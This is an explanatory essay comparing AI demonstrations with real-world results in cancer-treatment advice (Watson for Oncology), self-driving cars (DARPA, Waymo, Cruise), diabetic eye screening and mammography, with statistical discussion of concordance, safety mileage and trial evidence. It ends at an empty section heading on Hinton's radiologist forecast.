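Most published evidence for Watson for Oncology concerned concordance, or how often its advice matched doctors' decisions. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies of the program. The table shows three of them, each comparing Watson with a hospital's team of specialists. The total counts a match whether Watson recommended the team's treatment or only listed it for consideration.

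| Country | Cancer | Patients | Watson recommended the team's choice | Watson listed it for consideration | Total agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Breast | 638 | 62% | 31% | 93% |
| South Korea | Colorectal | 656 | 48.9% | 16.9% | 65.8% |
| China | Stomach | 235 | 43% | 11.5% | 54.5% |

The lowest and highest agreement rates in the 26 studies were 11.9%, among 42 stomach cancer patients, and 95.8%, among 24 ovarian cancer patients. Both came from one Chinese study of several cancers. A Danish hospital that found about 33% agreement decided not to buy the program.

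Some of this variation had little to do with medical judgement. In a Chinese study of breast cancer that had spread, two-fifths of the disagreements arose because Watson recommended drugs that were unavailable in China. In the South Korean colorectal study, agreement on advanced cases fell from 64.2% to 20.3% after insurance began to cover a newer class of drugs. Doctors started using these drugs, while Watson kept recommending older chemotherapy.

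High agreement would not have shown that patients got better care either. A program that always gives the advice doctors would have followed anyway may save them time, but it can't improve their decisions. When a program disagrees with doctors, the agreement rate doesn't show who was right. A program that gave better advice than doctors would have to disagree with them sometimes, which would lower its concordance score. IBM's 90% figure from MD Anderson and the studies that now use this measure on language models giving medical advice have the same problem.

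According to STAT, Norden's slides similarly criticised the concordance studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely", and included a warning that a rigorous study, carried out while IBM was already selling the product, could be "embarrassing at best". In public, Norden had dismissed the idea that IBM should have run a clinical trial before selling the program, arguing that nobody has run a randomised trial of parachutes. The comparison is poor because a second opinion that usually matches the first lacks the enormous and obvious benefit of a parachute.

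One study came closer to testing whose advice was better. Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, compared 313 pairs of treatments at a Bangkok hospital, each pairing Watson's choice with the treating doctors'. Where the two differed, four of the hospital's oncologists judged them without knowing which was Watson's. They found Watson's choice unacceptable in 75 pairs (24%) and the doctors' choice unacceptable in 47 (15%). The test favoured the doctors by defining "acceptable" as consistent with the hospital's own practice, but it also helped Watson by leaving out patients for whom its recommended treatment was unavailable in Thailand. Several of the researchers worked for IBM. MYCIN had done better against doctors in a similar blinded comparison some forty years earlier,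 though with only ten cases.

A few studies did look at survival. In *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020) report that among 235 stomach cancer patients in China, those whose treatment matched Watson's advice survived an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the others. However, the researchers looked back at past cases, so Watson had not changed anyone's treatment. Patients too frail or too poor for the standard treatment are less likely to receive the treatment Watson recommends and also likely to die sooner. Wu and colleagues raise a similar concern about a colorectal cancer study, in which patients with advanced cancer had both lower agreement with Watson and worse survival.

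The program was most promising for doctors who were not specialists. In an American study of 88 breast cancer cases in the same review, breast cancer experts agreed with Watson 80.8% of the time whether or not they saw its advice. Doctors new to the field agreed with it 62.5% of the time before seeing its advice and 87.9% afterward. According to Scientific American, a hospital in Mongolia's capital with no cancer specialists followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. A manager at the hospital's majority owner called this a great benefit but gave no figures on how patients fared. Still, a generalist who can see what a New York specialist would usually choose plausibly gives better treatment than one who can't.

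### The sale of Watson Health

Watson did somewhat better at first on a task closer to the quiz. Cancer specialists at the University of North Carolina who had seen the *Jeopardy!* match expected an answer machine. They and IBM's engineers "talked past each other for about a year", the cancer centre's former head told Lohr. The two groups then used Watson to match a patient's gene mutations to those mentioned in thousands of research papers. It sometimes found treatments that the doctors might have missed. The resulting product, Watson for Genomics, did not sell well enough, and IBM discontinued it at the end of 2020. IBM also shelved Watson for Oncology.

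Watson's language technology lasted longer in simpler tasks. By 2021, companies were using Watson Assistant to answer routine customer enquiries, and IBM claimed 40,000 customers across all its Watson products. These uses were helpful but much less ambitious than the "moon shot" in health care that IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, had promised.

For its Watson Health division, IBM spent more than $4 billion buying companies that held medical data, bills and scans. In 2022, it sold the division's assets to the investment firm Francisco Partners for about $1 billion, according to the *IBM Watson* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, and the business became a company called Merative.

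## Self-driving cars, from the DARPA races to robotaxis

Self-driving cars are the clearest case of a famous demonstration leading to a useful service, although the service took about fifteen years to arrive. Watson was demonstrated on a quiz show and then applied to medicine, whereas the cars were deployed for the task they had demonstrated. The winners of the 2005 and 2007 DARPA races drove with nobody at the wheel, and passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco now pay for driverless rides. City streets are much harder to drive than a race course, but most of the delay came from having to make the cars drive well almost every time rather than once.

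### Three races

In 2004 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, offered $1 million to any team whose vehicle could cross the Mojave Desert by itself. Congress wanted a third of the military's ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. No vehicle finished the roughly 142-mile course. The best one covered 7.5 miles before it got stuck on a rock, according to Buntz (2025), in *DARPA Grand Challenge at 21*.

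DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race in October 2005, over 132 miles of scrub, tunnels and cliff roads. Stanley, a modified Volkswagen from Stanford University, won in just under seven hours, and four other vehicles also finished. DARPA gave the teams the route as a list of satellite coordinates two hours before the start. On the last mountain pass, the safe track differed from these coordinates, and in many places driving 66 cm further left would have wrecked the car. Stanley therefore could not rely on the coordinates alone and used its lasers to find drivable ground within the route corridor. DARPA paused any vehicle that another was about to overtake, so Stanley did not have to deal with traffic.

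The third race, the Urban Challenge of 3 November 2007, added traffic. Eleven driverless vehicles shared the roads of a closed air force base in Victorville, California, with about 50 cars driven by people. The driverless vehicles had to cover about 60 miles in six hours while obeying California's traffic laws, which meant taking turns at junctions, merging, overtaking and parking. Six finished, with Carnegie Mellon University's Boss first and Stanford's Junior second.

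The 2007 course had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, and speeds stayed below about 30 mph. DARPA also gave each team a digital map that marked the lanes and stop signs, so the cars did not have to detect them. DARPA still removed five of the eleven vehicles, and two of the finishers collided at low speed. The race was good evidence that a car could follow traffic rules among other cars for an afternoon, but it did not test how a car would respond to a child running into the road, the kind of event that matters most on a city street.

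### From the races to Google

Google began its self-driving project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team. It also hired Chris Urmson, technical leader of the Carnegie Mellon team that won in 2007, and Dmitri Dolgov, who had worked on Stanford's entry that year. Scale lists Dolgov among the project's founders. He now helps run Waymo, the company the project became in 2016.

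Some of the technology came from the races too. Stanley's five laser scanners had a range of 30 to 40 metres. The 2005 race led David Hall, an inventor who had competed, to build a spinning laser sensor that scanned all around the car. The sensor cost $75,000 in 2007, and Google used it on its first self-driving cars. Detailed maps also remained in use. Waymo (2026) describes its maps as a kind of memory that a car uses alongside its sensors, and says they let it offer a fully driverless service from the first trip. Most of the software has since been replaced. Stanley relied on hand-designed rules and features, whereas today's cars use large neural networks trained on recorded driving.

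Google's founders asked the team to demonstrate that a car could complete ten 100-mile routes in California without a person taking over. The team finished all ten in 2010. It could attempt each route as often as it liked, so success required only one complete run of each.

Ten more years passed before the public could ride without a driver. In October 2015 a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode alone through Austin in a Google car. In 2017 Waymo began carrying selected "early riders" around Phoenix with an employee in the driver's seat, and Smithsonian Magazine put their number at 400. Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. San Francisco followed in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, in a limited form, Austin in 2024. Growth was slow at first and then very fast. Waymo's cars drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024,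 according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026).

### What the companies forecast

In September 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. He was nearly right if Waymo's 2017 rides count, though those had an employee on board to supervise. Rides without an employee came three years later than he predicted.

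In August 2016 Ford promised a car with no steering wheel or pedals for ride services in 2021. It never launched one, and in October 2022 it shut down Argo AI, the self-driving company it had been funding. In April 2019 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Tesla began a small pilot in Austin in June 2025, with employees riding along to monitor the cars.

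All three forecasts were too optimistic, and all three speakers had products or shares to promote. But people in Phoenix had been riding in driverless taxis for two years by the time of Ford's failure in 2022, so that failure did not prove such taxis were impossible.

### One perfect drive

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, has described how a demonstration misled him. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a friend at Google's self-driving project took him for a drive around Palo Alto in about 2014. The car drove perfectly, and Karpathy concluded that the technology was very close. Nobody had to intervene during the ride, according to Latent Space's notes on one of his talks.

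A passenger could learn little about the reliability of Google's self-driving cars from one short ride. Google reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles that between September 2014 and November 2015, test drivers took over 341 times because the system had failed or safety required it. The cars drove themselves about 424,000 miles in that period, so this happened roughly once every 1,240 miles. At that rate, a ten-mile ride has a 99% chance of needing no such takeover.

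Google also simulated what would have happened if its drivers had not stepped in, and found that the cars would have hit something in 13 cases, or about once every 33,000 miles. At that rate, a passenger would have needed thousands of rides to experience a collision. By contrast, human drivers in the US have a police-reported crash about once every 526,000 miles. The comparison is loose, because people don't report most minor bumps, but it suggests that the cars still needed to improve a lot.

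Karpathy explains the delay as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has its first nine, and each additional nine, to 99% and then 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. He guesses that his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in five years. The march of nines is only a rule of thumb, but it fits the history better than the assumption that a working prototype is nearly a product. Dolgov apparently puts it more strongly, regarding a working demonstration as at most 1% of the job, according to Summify's *Waymo Co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov*.

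Patel objected that other products might cross the gap between demonstration and deployment faster than self-driving cars did. Developers spent much of the decade teaching cars to recognise their surroundings and make sense of unfamiliar scenes, and newer AI models already have much of that ability. Karpathy was not sure how much of it they really have without further work. He thought the delay would be long wherever mistakes have very serious consequences, which includes some software as well as cars, and short where the consequences are minor.

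### How many miles would be enough?

A single drive shows almost nothing about how safe a self-driving car is. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, calculated how much driving would be needed to judge safety by deaths. Its baseline was the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, based on 32,719 road deaths that year.

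Let λ be the chance of a fatal crash in any one mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − λ)^*n*, which for a very small λ is almost exactly e^(−λ*n*). Now suppose that a fleet of self-driving cars is no safer than human drivers, so that λ = 1.09 × 10^−8. If the fleet has driven so far that a clean record would then have had only a 5% chance, the clean record is good evidence that the fleet is in fact safer. That happens when

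e^(−λ*n*) = 1/20, or *n* = ln(20)/λ = 2.996/(1.09 × 10^−8) ≈ 275 million miles.

"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of US drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. By the same formula, if a car completes a ten-mile ride without needing help, that shows with 95% confidence only that it needs help no more than once every 3.3 miles on average.

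Kalra and Paddock called 275 million miles a lower bound. A company whose cars had a death rate like that of human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, and observe about 96 deaths, to estimate the rate to within 20%. Measuring the rate of less serious events takes much less driving because they are more common. Americans report 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so a company could show a lower rate by driving under 4 million miles without an injury.

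The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same risk, that crashes are independent of each other and that the system doesn't change. In practice companies update their software constantly, so the early miles were driven by versions no longer in use. The calculation also uses the national death rate as its benchmark, although that rate includes deaths on motorcycles, motorways and country roads.

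The assumption most open to criticism in RAND's calculation is that nobody dies. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes a crash in San Francisco on 19 January 2025. An empty Waymo had stopped at a red light with another car behind it when, by Waymo's account, a speeding SUV ran into them, causing a pile-up that killed one person. It was the first fatal crash to involve a fully driverless car, and the Waymo had done nothing wrong. Careful driving can't prevent every crash of this kind, so a safe fleet can easily fail a test that allows no deaths. Under RAND's other assumptions, a fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death.

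### Waymo's record in 2026

Waymo opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on 2 September 2026, bringing it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month it gave a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, about 51,000 a day and 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). But rides over the whole third quarter fell by 3% from the second, partly because July and August were weak. Waymo had also halted freeway trips for more than two months, until the end of July.

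By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. To assess their safety, Waymo compares their crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts below are calculated from its published crash rates and reductions.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
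|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | 82% |

Waymo builds its benchmark for human drivers from police crash records and traffic counts in the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. Police records miss roughly a third of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes, but it doesn't adjust the rates for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags. For its own cars, it uses the crash reports that federal law requires and counts every crash, regardless of fault.

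These choices are reasonable, and the gap is too large for chance to explain. If the benchmark is right, a count of only three serious crashes still implies a reduction of roughly 85% to 99%. But a poor match between the places where people and Waymos drive could distort the result, because Waymo's figure for serious crashes by human drivers is about four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

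An independent study found a smaller but still large advantage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, read the reports of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that over about 50 million miles, driverless Waymos had 68% fewer crashes worth reporting than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction in crashes worth reporting was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The researchers still relied on Waymo for the number of miles driven, which no American rule requires companies to publish and Waymo's competitors don't disclose.

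The comparison has other limits. Waymo's cars keep to city roads that the company has already mapped, according to Quartz (2026). The five areas in the comparison get little snow, and Waymo has too few freeway miles to analyse separately. The human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober person in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo's cars had no rider for nearly half of their California miles in the third quarter of 2026, which left fewer people to injure, although Waymo points out that airbags open whether or not anyone is on board.

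Waymo's remote staff also assisted its cars 161,824 times in California that quarter, or about five times per 1,000 miles. This assistance is part of how the service became reliable. A robotaxi can often stop and request help in a confusing situation, so it doesn't have to be right every time as long as it detects when it needs help.

The transport writer David Zipper argues in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026) that the question is still open. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, quoted in Waymo (2026), thinks the company now drives enough to make direct comparisons and finds it reassuring that the results agree across cities. Flannagan has the better case on injuries, at least for mapped city streets in mild weather, but Zipper's doubt is justified when it comes to deaths.

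At more than 4 million miles a week, Waymo must have passed RAND's 275 million miles in early July 2026. But that figure applied to a fleet with no fatal crashes, and Waymo has had at least two: the one in San Francisco and a later one in Tempe, Arizona, which Boing Boing (2025) reported that September. With two fatal crashes, the same method requires about 578 million miles. Two in 271 million miles is a rate of 0.7 per 100 million, below the human rate of 1.09, but with so few crashes the true rate could be as high as 2.3.

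Even the human rate of 1.09 is not quite comparable with Waymo's, because it counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while a count of Waymo's fatal crashes includes those in which its car was only one of several. The human rate would be higher if it were calculated in Waymo's way. Waymo says it has not driven enough to test fatal crashes on their own, and it reports them together with serious injuries. Its low rate of serious injuries makes a low death rate likely, because the same kinds of crash usually cause both, but the death rate has not yet been reliably measured.

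### Cruise

General Motors had a robotaxi company, Cruise, whose demonstrations looked much like Waymo's. Cruise opened driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in February 2022, and that June it became the first company allowed to charge for them there. In 2023 it reported that, over their first million driverless miles, its cars had been in fewer than half as many collisions as human drivers in similar conditions. In August 2023 California's regulators allowed Cruise and Waymo to run paid driverless taxis across San Francisco at any hour.

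On 2 October a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, Cruise had not at first shown it the part of the video that showed the dragging. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report.

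There had been warnings in August, when several Cruise cars stalled together and blocked a street, and another collided with a fire engine. The department then had Cruise halve its fleet. Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of Cruise's reported crashes serious enough for a police report, compared with under 20% for the other companies. This is weak evidence of a difference from Waymo, because the share also depends on how many trivial bumps a company reports, and Cruise never published the mileage needed for a proper comparison.

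A passenger choosing between the two services in the summer of 2023 could not have learned from a few smooth rides how either car would behave with a person trapped underneath it. A million miles of driving was also too little to show that Cruise's death rate was acceptable. By RAND's formula, a million miles without a death rules out only rates above 300 deaths per 100 million miles, about 275 times the rate for human drivers. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

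## Reading medical images: eye screening and mammography

Reading scans looked like one of the easiest medical jobs for AI. Watson for Oncology needed hospital staff to enter a patient's details, but a scan is already a digital file, and a biopsy or a panel of specialists can usually show whether a program read it correctly. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans. Ten years later, programs could read several kinds of image about as well as specialists, but clinics had taken most of the decade to benefit from them, and hospitals still wanted more radiologists than they could find.

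### Google's system for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness, but early detection and treatment can often save a patient's sight. Screening programmes therefore photograph the retinas of people with diabetes and have trained staff grade the pictures. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, half of whom work in Bangkok.

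In 2016 Gulshan and colleagues at Google reported in JAMA that a neural network could detect retinopathy serious enough to need a specialist. Its AUC (area under the curve) was 0.991 on the EyePACS-1 set of photographs, according to a 2026 review in Retinal Physician. AUC is the chance that a program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen picture with the disease than to one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1. Verily, a sister company of Google, obtained European approval for the system in 2018, according to Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*.

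A high score on one collection of photographs doesn't show that a program will work on another country's patients and cameras. *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Raumviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2018) therefore tested Google's system on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, taken in all 13 health regions with several makes of camera. It compared the system with the 13 doctors, nurses and technicians who graded pictures for those regions.

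*Sensitivity* is the share of diseased cases that a test catches, and *specificity* is the share of healthy cases that it clears. For retinopathy serious enough to refer, the system had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 96%, compared with 74% and 98% for the human graders. In a batch of 1,000 photographs of which 100 showed such disease, the system would catch 97 and raise about 39 false alarms, while the graders would catch 74 and raise about 16.

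The comparison probably favoured the system slightly. Specialists settled disagreements between the system and the human grader, and they tended to call doubtful cases diseased. This helped whichever side flagged disease more often, which was usually the system. The researchers also excluded 4,595 of the original 29,943 photographs, or 15%, because the system or the grader classed them as too poor to read. Excluding them is reasonable when measuring how well a program recognises disease, but a clinic still has to care for patients whose photographs are unreadable.

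### What happened in Thai clinics

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied how nurses used the system in 11 Thai clinics. Over eight months of regular visits, they watched eye screenings and interviewed staff. They report that before the system arrived, nurses emailed photographs to a specialist in batches and typically waited one to two weeks for an answer. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the process could take up to ten weeks. Google's system could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes, while the patient was still there.

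The system often gave no result. Google had designed it to reject unclear photographs rather than risk a wrong reading, and it rejected more than a fifth of all the photographs. For the trial that ran alongside the field study, Retinal Physician gives rejection rates ranging from 8% to 39%, presumably because conditions varied so much between clinics.

This happened partly because nurses in the Thai clinics were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. They also had to upload each photograph to Google's computers over the clinic's internet connection, and one nurse said that slow uploads had limited her clinic to ten patients in its first two hours. Watson could skip a *Jeopardy!* clue with little penalty, but patients whose photographs this system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or time off work.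 Rejections frustrated the nurses when they thought the eye looked healthy, and some lost time retaking or editing pictures.

The team addressed part of the problem without changing the software. According to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, it changed the rules so that an eye specialist reviewed each rejected photograph with the patient's records before anyone ordered a referral. The system also had clear benefits when it worked. Beede told MIT Technology Review that one nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool.

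*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports the accompanying trial, which covered 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. In detecting sight-threatening disease, the system was right 94.7% of the time and retina specialists who checked every image were right 93.5% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The 2018 study had also tested the system on sight-threatening disease, so the results are roughly comparable.

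| Test | Humans in the comparison | Sensitivity: system | Sensitivity: humans | Specificity: system | Specificity: humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored photographs (2018 study) | Regional graders | 92.7% | 60.3% | 97.6% | 99.7% |
| Patients in clinics (2022 study) | Retina specialists | 91.4% | 84.8% | 95.4% | 95.5% |

The test on stored photographs predicted the system's accuracy in clinics very well. The system's advantage over people in sensitivity fell from 32 percentage points to 7, probably because it was now compared with specialists rather than the programme's ordinary graders. The earlier test was much less useful for predicting whether nurses could take a usable photograph, send it quickly and act on the result.

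Accurate readings help patients only if treatment follows. Yuan and Lee's commentary on the 2022 trial, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (2022), called several of the hoped-for benefits "implied but unproven", including that patients who get a result on the spot are more likely to go to a specialist. Trials elsewhere have since supported that idea for AI screening in general. In a trial of 2,378 people at 24 hospitals in Tanzania, 35.9% of the patients in the AI group who needed a specialist saw one within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% in the standard screening group (LSHTM, *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care*, 2026). That is a large improvement, but almost two-thirds of the AI-group patients who needed a specialist still didn't see one in that time.

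Google's system had supported more than 600,000 screenings by October 2024, according to Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*. *Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, 2026) reports that the total had passed one million by March 2026, mostly through partners in India, Thailand and Australia. That averages roughly 280,000 screenings a year. Google's partners aim to provide six million free screenings in India and Thailand over ten years, which would require about twice that rate. These figures show regular use on a substantial scale ten years after the JAMA paper, but they don't measure how many patients kept their sight.

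Google's results don't carry over to other companies' products. The Retinal Physician review describes a test of seven programs on photographs of American veterans, in which sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. An English study ran eight systems with European approval on images from 201,438 screening visits in London. All eight caught at least 95.8% of the most advanced cases, about as many as human graders did, but the share of patients with no visible disease that they flagged ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%. If England's screening programme used the system with the fewest false alarms as a first filter, human graders would have 77% fewer visits to check, compared with 26% fewer for the system with the most.

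### Shortcut learning

Google's system read photographs from new clinics almost as well as those in its earlier tests, but many imaging programs do much worse at new sites. Mousa (2025) reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, an essay in the magazine Works in Progress, that performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals. Among models from 2024 whose makers disclosed the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from a single hospital.

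One cause of such drops is *shortcut learning*, in which a program relies on a clue that goes with the right answer in its training data but has nothing to do with the disease. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech and colleagues, 2018) reports strong signs of it in a neural network trained on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

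About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the NIH. A program could therefore do well by identifying where an X-ray came from, and Zech and colleagues showed that a network could identify the source more than 99.9% of the time. The clues included the metal markers that technicians put in the picture to tell left from right, because these markers look different at different hospitals.

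A short calculation shows how much the hospital alone gives away. Mount Sinai supplied about 91.5% of the X-rays with pneumonia but only about 20% of those without. Pick one X-ray of each kind at random. The chance that the one with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH is 0.915 × 0.80, or about 0.73. In another 25% or so of pairs, both come from the same hospital, and a guess is right half the time. A program that recognised the hospital and knew nothing about lungs would thus have an AUC of about

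0.73 + 0.25/2 ≈ 0.86,

which is higher than the real program's AUC in Indiana.

The researchers could not say exactly how much of their program's score came from such clues. A test at a hospital that supplied no training data can reveal the problem, but a test on more X-rays from the same two hospitals cannot, because the clues work there too. The 2018 study in Thailand was valuable because it tested Google's system on unfamiliar patients and cameras before any clinic relied on it.

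### Computer-aided detection, 1998 to 2018

Computer-aided detection (CAD), an earlier kind of software for reading mammograms (X-rays used to look for breast cancer), passed its tests and spread across the United States but brought patients no measurable benefit. CAD marked suspicious spots and left the decision to the radiologist. In reader studies, where radiologists interpret a fixed set of mammograms under test conditions, those with CAD did better than those without.

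The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved CAD for mammograms in 1998. From 2001, Medicare, the government's health insurance for older people, paid radiologists about $7 more per screening mammogram when they used it. By 2010, radiologists were using it on about 74% of American mammograms, according to Mousa. Judged by adoption alone, CAD was one of the most successful AI products in medicine.

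Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied how computer-aided detection (CAD) had affected patients, using about 430,000 mammograms taken from 200,000 women at 43 clinics in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington between 1998 and 2002. At the seven clinics that adopted CAD, doctors performed 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancers. Lehman and colleagues (2015) studied newer, digital mammograms and found that radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 screenings both with and without CAD. Medicare ended its extra payment for CAD in 2018, twenty years after the technology was approved.

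Reader studies may poorly predict how radiologists perform in the clinic, even without a computer's help. Mousa cites a study of 27 mammography readers that found almost no correlation between their accuracy on a standard test set and their accuracy on their own patients' mammograms. The sample is small, but if a test set can't predict how well a radiologist will do in the clinic, it is unlikely to predict how much a computer will help.

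The marks could also make radiologists less careful. In a 2004 experiment, breast-screening specialists who saw the software's marks found barely half of the cancers, while a separate group who read the same films without marks found 68%. The gap was widest for cancers that the software had missed, which suggests that the specialists took the absence of marks to mean that there was no cancer. In studies of double reading, in which two people read each mammogram, the second reader increased the number of cancers found and slightly reduced the number of women called back for more tests, whereas CAD increased callbacks by about 10% and found no more cancers.

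### Deep learning and the MASAI trial

Neural networks later became much better at reading mammograms than the old CAD software. McKinney and colleagues at Google tested a system on mammograms from 25,856 British and 3,097 American women, using biopsies to confirm which had cancer, and published the results in Nature in January 2020. The system outperformed expert radiologists on most of the mammograms, according to Tech Brew's *Google Claims Its AI Breast Cancer Screening Outperforms Human Experts* (2020).

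Six years later, no clinic had used Google's system to diagnose its patients, according to DeepLearning.AI's *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions*. The breast-imaging company iCAD had licensed the system in 2022, and iCAD and Google were still seeking regulatory approval.

Despite the delay, later tests have been consistent with the 2020 result. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues recently ran the system on 116,000 British mammograms from 2016. It caught 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first of the two radiologists who had read each mammogram. Both figures look low because the totals include cancers found up to three years later. The system raised slightly more false alarms, but the difference was within the range the researchers treated as equivalent. They also ran it on about 9,250 new scans at 12 clinics in 2023 and 2024 without showing anyone the results, and it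 again caught more cancers than the first radiologist. However, some doctors said they didn't trust its output, and accuracy tests can't measure how they would act on it.

Another company's program reached patients sooner, in a Swedish trial called Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or AI-supported screening, in which the program first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.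 The program also highlighted suspicious areas, as CAD had done.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a trial in which AI support reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44% and increased the number of cancers found by 29%. But finding more cancers doesn't necessarily help patients, because some tumours grow too slowly to cause harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. These include the cancers that the radiologists missed.

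| Result | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial doesn't establish that AI cuts interval cancers by 12%, which is how AusDoc's headline presented the first row. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the difference could easily be chance. The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse than standard screening, and the result narrowly met that target.

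The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, and it rises whether or not the extra cancers would ever have caused harm. The published rates imply that radiologists with AI found about 338 cancers at screening and that another 82 appeared later, compared with about 262 and 93 in the other group. Radiologists with AI therefore found about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Most of the extra cancers would probably have caused no symptoms within two years. Some may be dangerous tumours that doctors can now treat early, and others may be tumours that would never have harmed the woman. Only longer follow-up can show how many women benefited.

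MASAI is far better evidence than anything that supported CAD in 1998. It randomised patients in routine screening and found that AI support could cut radiologists' reading work by almost half, with no sign that they missed more cancers. But it was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography to have reported results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, so the randomised evidence comes from one program in one country. American clinics usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram, so they have no second reading to eliminate.

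### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

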